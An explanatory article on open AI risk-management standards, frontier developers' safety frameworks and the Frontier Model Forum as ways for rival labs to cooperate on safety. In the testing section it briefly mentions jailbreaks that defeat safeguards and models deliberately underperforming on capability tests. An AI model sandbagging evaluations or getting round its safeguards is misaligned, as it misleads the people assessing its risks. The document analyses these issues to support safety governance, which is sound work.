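# Open standards for AI risk management as a way for rival frontier developers to cooperate on safety

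## What an open risk standard is and why rivals might share one

An open standard for AI risk management is a published document on how developers should find, test for and limit the dangers of their AI systems, which outsiders may read, use and help to write. The idea matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Each has safety teams that test new models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse and advise on whether a model is fit for release, and each has written its own rules for this work. Supporters of open standards hope that rivals could share some of those rules while still competing over everything else.

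Risk management is much older than AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Managers usually divide the work into five steps: identify, analyse, evaluate, treat and monitor. For example, if a chatbot might help someone grow a pathogen, a safety team identifies the risk by describing who might misuse the model and how. It analyses the risk by estimating likelihood and harm, mostly from tests of the model. It then evaluates the result against the level of risk the company has decided to accept. If the risk is too high, the team treats it by training the model to refuse, filtering the answers, restricting access or holding back the release. After release, the team monitors how people use the model, because the estimate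 may have been wrong.

A standard can apply at any of these steps, and the step largely determines how much it constrains a company. A company could accept a shared list of dangers and change almost nothing, but a shared limit on acceptable risk would restrict what it may sell.

### Four senses of "open"

People use "open" for at least four properties of a standard, and a document can have one of them without the others.

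An open standard may be free to read, but many standards bodies do not require it to be. A group of these bodies agreed that an open standard may carry "a reasonable fee", in a resolution that ITU (the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency) hosts on its website.

A standard may be open in the sense that outsiders can help write it. ITU's *Definition of "Open Standards"* focuses mostly on this, requiring that any interested party can reasonably take part, that no single interest group dominates, and that the drafters consider and answer comments. An industry definition from the Business Software Alliance, reproduced by Cover Pages, is narrower. It opens the process to "all qualified industry players", which might exclude a university laboratory or a campaign group.

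An open standard may be free of patent fees. Some standards describe a patented method, so anyone who follows them owes the patent holder money. The ITU lets the patent holder offer either a free licence or a paid one on reasonable terms, as long as every applicant can get it. Many open-source programmers would not call a standard open if it required a paid licence.

An open risk standard may also take the form of reusable code. If developers have only a written instruction to test a model for hacking ability, each has to build its own test. Publishing the test as software lets rivals run the same one.

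In *A Call for Action*, the engineer and lecturer Krechmer (2008) traced the confusion over what "open" means to the different people involved. Those who write standards want open meetings and consensus, while those who implement them want no charge, no barrier to their own inventions and no advantage for a competitor. A frontier developer is likely to care most that the standard gives no competitor an advantage, and free access to the text does nothing to guarantee that.

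None of the four senses requires open model weights. The weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. A company can publish its testing methods, and even its testing software, while keeping the weights private.

### The general standards

Three general documents supply much of the vocabulary for later work on AI risk. The NIST framework is the easiest to obtain. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST released it free of charge in January 2023 after three workshops and two drafts open to public comment. Its core has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's culture. "Map" establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect, in enough detail for an initial decision on whether to build it. "Measure" covers testing and tracking the risks found in mapping, and "manage"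 covers prioritising and responding to them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into dozens of desired outcomes but says they are not a checklist, and organisations may choose the ones that suit them. One outcome is that a system's remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance, so two developers could both achieve this outcome while accepting very different dangers. NIST is now revising the framework, according to its project overview, *AI Risk Management Framework*. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a compliance blog and so a weak source, reports that the White House ordered the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The blog expects the four functions to remain.

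ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards through committees of national bodies. IEC (2023) sells it as a 51-page document dated 18 December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies and procedures through which an organisation of any size governs its use or development of AI. The system follows a plan-do-check-act cycle. An organisation can obtain a certificate that it meets the requirements, and BSI, the British standards body, promotes the standard on that ground in *ISO/IEC 42001*. The certificate covers the organisation, an approach that Danish Standards, in *ISO/IEC 42001*, contrasts with examining the details of specific AI applications. A rival who sees the certificate learns that the company has a working procedure, but little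 about whether its newest model is dangerous.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is a guide to managing the risks particular to AI. IEC (2023), which sells it for 155 Swiss francs, describes it as guidance that any organisation can adapt. TrustThink's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 Information Technology* (2025), a secondary catalogue entry, adds that it applies ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management in any industry, across the life of an AI system from design to retirement. The entry also lists it as not certifiable, which makes sense because it gives advice rather than requirements an auditor could check.

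Anyone can read and comment on the NIST framework, but NIST's own staff write it. A formal consensus process produces the ISO documents, which cost money. They may also involve patents. ISO/IEC invited recipients of the final draft of *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) to report any relevant patent rights. All three documents leave the hardest number, how much risk is too much, to the company.

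### How a shared standard could produce cooperation

The most obvious benefit of two frontier developers adopting the same standard is a common vocabulary. If one company's safety team warns that a model poses a "high" cybersecurity risk, the other company's team can act on the warning only if it knows what the first team means by "high". NIST notes a similar problem between companies that build AI systems and companies that deploy them, which may measure risk differently.

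Comparable evidence is harder to produce because a test score depends on the questions, the tools the model could use and the number of attempts it had. Two scores with the same label may therefore describe different experiments. NIST lists the documentation of test sets, metrics and tools among its outcomes, but it conceded in 2023 that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk. A standard cannot supply the missing measurement science, but it can make companies report what they did in the same form. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST took a step in that direction in July 2026 with draft templates for public documents about AI systems. NIST took comments until September 16 and plans to pass the final draft to a standards body.

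A common format also makes checking easier. In a conformity assessment, the developer or an outsider examines whether a product or organisation meets a specification, a document that states requirements precisely enough to be checked. If companies share a format, an auditor can use the same methods for each client instead of starting afresh, and a bank that builds a service on a developer's model can reuse the developer's evidence instead of repeating the tests.

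A shared standard can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of safeguards, which cost money and, worse for a company in a race, take time. A developer that holds a model back for a month of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. If both have adopted the same standard, and each can see that the other follows it, neither has to fear falling behind because it was cautious. This is the most valuable of the four effects but also the least certain, because it depends on what each company believes about the other.

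### When adopting pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, examined that dependence while all three were at OpenAI. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators punish unsafe products. They argued that these pressures are weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Competition then rewards speed. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals follow, and all of them end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, with more dangerous products. They argued that this has not happened with medicines, where speed to market is also very valuable, because regulation and liability already penalize drug companies for their failures.

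They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- high trust: each company is confident that the others will cooperate
- shared upside: all gain a lot if all cooperate
- low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not
- low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting the others' caution
- shared downside: all do badly if nobody cooperates

"Cooperate" here means only that a company maintains an acceptable level of safety work. It can still try to build the better product, and any joint arrangement has to comply with competition law.

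A standard most directly affects trust. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes each company can tell whether the other is keeping an agreement, when in practice the agreement may be too vague to tell. A precise standard would help define what counts as breaking it. A standard has less effect on the other four conditions, which concern what each company stands to gain or lose.

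A small game illustrates the difference. The numbers are invented, but the decision rule is the one Askell and colleagues use. Two developers each choose whether to adopt a costly safeguard. Each gets 4 if both adopt it and 2 if neither does. If only one adopts it, that developer gets 0 and its rival gets 3.

Let *p* be the probability that one developer assigns to the other adopting the standard. Adopting is worth 4*p* on average, and not adopting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Adopting is at least as good as not adopting when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, or *p* is at least 2/3. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

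In this game, credible documentation can change the outcome without changing the payoffs. A developer that thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of adopting the safeguard expects a payoff of 2 from adopting and 2.5 from holding out, so it holds out, even though both would be better off if both adopted it. If the rival then publishes test results and a description of its safeguard in a form that outsiders can check, and the developer's estimate rises to 80 percent, the expected payoff is 3.2 from adopting and 2.8 from holding out, so the developer adopts.

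If the payoff for holding out while the rival adopts rises from 3 to 5, a company gains more by exploiting a cautious rival than by joining it. Not adopting is then worth 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival adopts, and this is always more than the 4*p* from adopting. Even a developer certain that its rival will adopt does better by holding out, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and better information about the rival does not solve it.

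A penalty can make adopting worthwhile. If every developer that does not adopt loses 1.5, holding out is worth 0.5 + 3*p*, and adopting is worthwhile once *p* reaches 1/2. With a penalty of 2, adopting is worthwhile whatever the rival does.

| Version of the game | Both adopt | Neither adopts | Lone adopter | Its rival | Adopting pays when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 each | 2 each | 0 | 3 | at least 2/3 |
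| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 each | 2 each | 0 | 5 | never |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a penalty of 1.5 | 4 each | 0.5 each | 0 | 3.5 | at least 1/2 |

Documentation can therefore solve a Stag Hunt but not a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is unclear which game frontier developers are playing, and the answer may differ from one safeguard to the next. Askell and colleagues expect a close race to make cooperation harder, because a small lead is then worth more. They also concede that being first may bring less advantage than companies suppose, which would make cooperation easier.

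The penalty could be a fine, customers refusing to buy, or expulsion from an industry body. But the record of self-regulation that Askell and colleagues cite suggests that someone has to be able to impose one. They compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, and one likely reason is that a government regulator can back it with real sanctions.

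Repeated interaction can partly solve this problem. Companies that meet repeatedly can punish a rival's defection by dropping their own restraint next time, and that threat can partly substitute for a penalty. The threat works only if they notice the defection, so documentation helps here too. It also works only if the companies will meet again. Askell and colleagues warn that if progress is so fast that one lead could settle the contest, the race comes closer to a game played once.

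## The companies' own safety frameworks

NIST and ISO wrote general standards for AI systems of every kind. Frontier developers have written their own safety frameworks for the most severe risks. A safety framework is a published policy on how a company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Anyone can read these documents for free, and they are the closest thing to a public promise that a rival can consult when deciding whether to match an expensive safeguard. But each company decides what its own framework contains and when to change it.

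### From risk domain to release decision

A company starts by choosing which risks to track. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

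For each risk, staff develop a threat model, which describes how someone could use a model's abilities to cause harm. They then set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and a "Critical" one opens a route with no precedent. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes both definitions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

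The next step is testing. A careless test can make a dangerous model look safe, so testers try to draw out the most the model can do, for instance by giving it software tools or training it further on the task. Microsoft first checks for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs the full assessment only if it finds them. Naver, a South Korean developer, promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

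If a model crosses a threshold, the company applies two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft, and deployment measures, such as filters, monitoring and restricted access, make the released model harder to misuse. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability. For a Critical capability, it requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

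The last step is the decision, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI makes it. Staff send a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

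### Twelve policies with a common outline

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had begun a series of technical reports on the subject. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published a policy, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish one.

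METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve policies.

| Element | What the company sets out | Policies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will stop a release | 9 |
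| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies explain how they might change their policy, but only eight give conditions for halting development. These counts measure only whether a policy includes an element, so a firm promise and a vague intention count equally.

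The companies' frameworks also address different risks. The most common threat models in METR's comparison are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and models that pursue goals of their own. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, concentrates on more immediate harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

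### One finding, three duties

Biological risk is a good test of whether these policies are compatible, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for it. The table shows the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, beside the other two companies' thresholds as METR quoted them in December 2025.

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
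|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | A well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to design and deploy a novel weapon, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
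| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | None |

Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each find that a model connected to laboratory equipment can synthesise a known, regulated pathogen with no human help. OpenAI would class this ability as Critical and would have to apply safeguards during development. Anthropic's upper threshold would not apply, because the pathogen is not novel. Under its lower threshold, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including access controls and classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content). Google DeepMind would first have to estimate how much expected harm the ability adds in its reference scenarios. If the ability adds enough, the company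 would turn to a list of measures that it "may" apply.

The companies also use different baselines to judge how much a model helps a novice. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its upper threshold. A company might measure a model's effect by giving the model to one group of novices and letting a second group use only the internet. If the second group can use today's AI-assisted search engines, the trial matches none of the three baselines and probably understates the model's effect.

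The frameworks can also mean different things by the same words. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI calls harm severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

One company therefore cannot simply adopt another's conclusion that a model is above or below a threshold. It could still use the underlying evidence if the other company supplied the tasks, the tools, the control group and the raw scores. A company's own results can also go out of date when its thresholds change. In 2025 Anthropic's top threshold concerned help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. It now concerns well-funded teams, so a result under the old threshold does not show whether a model reaches the new one.

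### What the general standards would add

Ziosi and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, including ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and the standard for medical devices. They concluded that the companies' frameworks are concrete but poorly justified, while the standards are systematic but too abstract for frontier AI.

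The companies mostly start from a fixed list of dangers and rarely explain how they would discover others. They also seldom justify where they set their thresholds. The biggest gap is that they rarely explain how a test result, such as a score on a biology test, translates into a chance of harm. ISO's approach requires an organisation to turn its analysis into an estimate of likelihood and severity. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the companies' practice with aviation, where the accepted rate of catastrophic failure is below one per billion flight hours. Engineers can design an aircraft to that number and regulators can check the calculation, which is not possible with a threshold such as "meaningful" help to a novice.

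The international standards also have gaps. They were written for systems with a known purpose, while a frontier model has thousands of uses. They rarely cover stress-testing of models by outsiders, filters against misuse, or staged release. ISO reviews a standard every five years, which is far too slow for a field where Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy in less than three years.

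Even the word "evaluation" causes confusion. AI developers usually use it to mean a test of a model, but in ISO's vocabulary, risk evaluation is the later step of deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Two teams could both report completing an evaluation when one had only run the tests.

The medical-device standard also lets a manufacturer rely on the risk analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically assessing how the differences between the two could lead to hazards. Meta and Anthropic already use comparisons with other models to decide what to test, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether either company examines the differences in this way. A similar rule for AI would give rival developers a procedure for using each other's findings that accounts for the differences between their models.

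They recommend that future standards for frontier AI keep the companies' specific tests and safeguards but tie each threshold to the likelihood and severity of harm. They also recommend that companies justify their thresholds, decide in advance how they would respond to each result, and assess the risk that remains after they apply safeguards.

### A framework from other dangerous industries

The research organisation SaferAI proposed a fuller design in a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues. The design adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance to frontier AI, and divides risk management into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

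The central idea is to pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. A company first states its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and a key control indicator, such as the share of attacks its safeguards stop. When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold. If the company cannot meet the control threshold, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

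For example, a company might decide to accept no more than a 1 percent chance per year that its model enables a cyberattack costing $1 billion. It could then require that, once a model completes half of a set of expert hacking tasks, fewer than one in a hundred attempts to trick it past its safeguards succeed. These numbers are invented, and a real company would have to show why one in a hundred keeps the risk within that limit, which is hard because it requires modeling how attackers behave. The design would help rivals even if they disagreed about how much risk to accept, because they could still use the same hacking tasks and report the same success rate.

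### Scores on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, turned this design into 65 criteria and scored the twelve published frameworks against them. Their study first appeared in December 2025, and they have since revised it. Each of the four parts of SaferAI's design counts for a quarter of the total. Within each part, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each to be. They gave each framework between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, with lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

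The scores were low. Anthropic got 34 percent and OpenAI 33, followed by G42, an Emirati company, with 24. Meta got 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon got 18 each, xAI and NVIDIA 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The researchers meant the benchmark to be demanding. They note that low scores may be natural in a field this young, since older industries took decades to develop the practices behind the criteria.

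| Part of the framework | Median | Highest company score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The last column shows the "peer ceiling", the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. It is 51 percent, almost three times the median. Stelling and colleagues infer that companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, without waiting for new research. The room for improvement is greatest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators learned long ago how to run audits and risk committees. There is less to copy in risk analysis, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that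 the methods it needs may not exist yet.

However, the 28 percent ceiling for risk analysis looks like an error. It equals OpenAI's score, but G42 scored 90 percent and OpenAI only 10 on one risk analysis criterion, the level of security a dangerous model requires. A company that combined the best of both would score above 28 percent. The true overall ceiling is therefore probably somewhat higher than 51 percent, which strengthens the argument for copying.

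There are better reasons to doubt the study's results. The researchers scored only what companies wrote, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy. Firms outside the leading five scored highest on 24 of the 65 criteria, and a firm with less capable models may be more willing to make ambitious promises because it doesn't expect to have to keep them. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, a connection the study discloses. The study and the Oxford memo don't independently confirm each other, because Campos is an author of both and of the design behind the criteria.

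Some of the lowest scores were in areas that matter a great deal to a rival looking for reassurance. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Eight of the twelve scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the rest scored 10 percent. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent. No company promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference, so an outside report might be favourable only because the company had a say in it.

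Anthropic has since made a partial promise of this kind. Under version 3.4 of its policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. But the policy automatically requires a review only when a report both covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and omits important information from its public version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can also ask for a review.

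Companies varied just as widely in their commitments to share information with peers and governments. G42 and Anthropic both scored 90 percent on this measure. Anthropic had committed to passing findings about dangerous weapons capabilities to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI scored 10 percent because it did not specify what it would share.

### When a company rewrites its own rules

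A company that writes its own framework can also weaken it. Stelling and colleagues tracked two cases in 2025. xAI had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind replaced the names of its internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed a numerical example from its threshold for automated AI research. It also began to allow release decisions based on how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Neither company published reasons for the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

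Anthropic has explained its revisions more fully. Anthropic (2026) publicly lists every version and includes an admission from October 2024 that the company completed one round of tests three days late. The company extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline produced rushed work. Critics could call the change a weaker commitment, but they can examine and dispute the company's reasons because it published them.

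The largest revision came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. However, the company had reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic (2026) said it had changed the policy after more than two years of learning about its benefits and shortcomings. The new version no longer included a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

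Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice produces a bad result for everyone. The total risk from AI depends on all developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

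In place of the pledge, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which gives rivals much less to rely on than a promise to pause would.

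Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for the change. But they also report a criticism researchers made of earlier frameworks that applies to version 3.0 too. If companies measure their duties against their competitors' behaviour, each can justify lowering its standards when another does. The Frontier Model Forum has made the opposite point, that fixed thresholds could penalise a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Both points hold in the game described earlier. A developer that adopts a safeguard alone gets the worst payoff, but waiting for the others helps keep everyone at a lower payoff than if all adopted it.

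Anthropic makes some of its promises conditional on how it compares with its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it will match their level of safety, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to catch up, but it does not promise to delay.

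This is close to the strategy that works in a Stag Hunt, where a company should adopt a safeguard once it is confident enough that the others will. The weak point is the evidence, since Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which of these situations it is in, and that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers need to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that, until governments set up such bodies, standards organisations and auditors could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

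## The Frontier Model Forum

Six of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* list. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, names the same six members. xAI, NVIDIA and the leading Chinese developers are not members.

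The Forum has three tasks: to identify good safety practices and support the writing of standards, to advance safety research, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on severe dangers to the public, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Who runs it and who pays for it

The Forum is a non-profit with the US tax status of a trade association. It is funded by membership fees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Forum also relies on its member firms for technical expertise.

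Each member has a seat on the board that oversees the director. Four of the six board members listed in the annual report worked in policy or external affairs. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, although its tax status would allow it. At the launch, the founders promised in the Forum's *Our purpose* that it would also have an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance includes only the director and the members' board.

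To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company slightly behind the leaders can still qualify.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme backed by the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant helped fund the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it, so rival companies can test their models on the same questions.

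### What the technical reports recommend

By September 2026 the Forum had published eighteen short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, all free to read. Four of the reports came out between April and August 2025 and cover the main parts of a safety framework: capability assessments, risk categories and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessments. For example, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes "robustness" assessments, which examine a developer's safety claims using methods different from the developer's own. The fifth report, from February 2026, covers cyber risks.

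The Frontier Model Forum's report on testing, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes three ways to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability.

| Method | What testers do | Reassuring result | Main weakness | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability assessment | Compare the new model with an older one, mostly on automated tests | The new model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or similar to one that safeguards made safe and will get the same safeguards | Test scores say little directly about real attacks | Days |
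| Bottleneck assessment | Test a skill whose absence, experts believe, holds attackers back | The model can't supply the skill | The experts may have chosen the wrong skill | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if results are worrying |
| Threat simulation | Have people attempt a large part of an attack, using safe substitutes, with and without the model | The model makes little difference | A small trial can miss a real effect | Too costly to run for every model |

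A company can start with the method that needs the fewest resources and try another only if the first doesn't settle the question. If a new model does much better than its predecessor on biology questions, for example, comparing the two cannot show that the new model is safe. The testers then look at a skill that novices lack, such as troubleshooting virology experiments. If novices with the model still perform well below experts, the company can take that as evidence that lacking the skill remains an obstacle. If the model removes every obstacle the experts can name, the company can run a simulation that compares novices with and without the model.

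Clearing a new model by comparing it with an older one is risky because the company may have misjudged the older model. If it did, the mistake carries over to every later model cleared this way.

### Where members agree and where each decides alone

The report draws mainly on the members' own practices and presents several of them as common. Developers test a model that is the same as, or very similar to, the one they will release. They also test a version that refuses fewer requests, because attackers can often get past refusals with jailbreaks (prompts or other tricks that defeat a model's safeguards). Testers check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, since the model may have refused to answer or deliberately performed badly. They may treat results as valid only for a limited time, because people keep finding better prompts and tools after a release. Most frontier developers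 also keep the team that assesses a model separate from the team that builds it.

But the Forum leaves most of the important decisions to each company. In five of the report's seven sections, the Forum says developers "may adapt" the approaches to their circumstances, and it accepts that any method that "rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions" may be equally valid. Each company decides how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, which training runs to test, whether to write down its plan before testing, and whether to start a limited release while tests continue.

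Each company also decides what result is too dangerous. The Forum concedes that the report doesn't give detailed guidance on when a capability calls for more safeguards, and leaves this to future work. Two members could therefore follow the report and reach opposite decisions. Suppose novices using a model score 60 percent on a virology test where experts average 70. A company that sets its limit at the expert average could conclude that lack of expertise remains an obstacle. Another might set its limit at 50 percent to allow a safety margin, and strengthen its safeguards.

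The report also does not make developers' benchmark scores comparable. The Forum warns that developers run and score the same benchmarks differently. It recommends consistent prompting but does not specify a common set of prompts, tools and scoring rules.

The Forum has reported more agreement on biology. In May 2025, its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* announced an "emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold". However, when METR compared the companies' policies that December, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still measuring a model's help against different baselines, so the consensus had not yet produced a threshold that one company could borrow from another.

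The members' model reports, which record a model's risk assessment, test results and safeguards, also differed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. Each included useful details about chemical and biological tests that the others left out. The Forum published its guidance that spring, so the comparison is better evidence of how much the companies' reporting differed before the guidance than of whether the guidance worked.

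The guidance also dates quickly, as the Forum acknowledged when it called the report a snapshot. Once every new model scores near the top of a test, the test can no longer show which is more capable. In April 2025 the Forum listed SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, as a common test of autonomous ability. Meserole told Congress that by early 2026 the leading models scored around 80 percent on a version of that test. Anthropic then reported 93 percent for its Mythos model.

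### Why sharing findings required a contract

Companies cannot safely publish everything they learn. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for biological test results: some for the public, some only for trusted experts, and some for the company to keep private. That same month, its members signed an information-sharing agreement, a contract under which rivals can pass each other specified safety findings in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of finding:

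- vulnerabilities: flaws in a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data
- threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, with information on the attackers and their methods
- capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

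Before signing, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. That was relatively easy because both companies were releasing the material anyway. Unpublished findings are harder to share. If Google discovers a jailbreak, Anthropic needs the exact prompt to test it on its own model. But the prompt is also a working attack, and explaining why it works might reveal how Google's filters operate.

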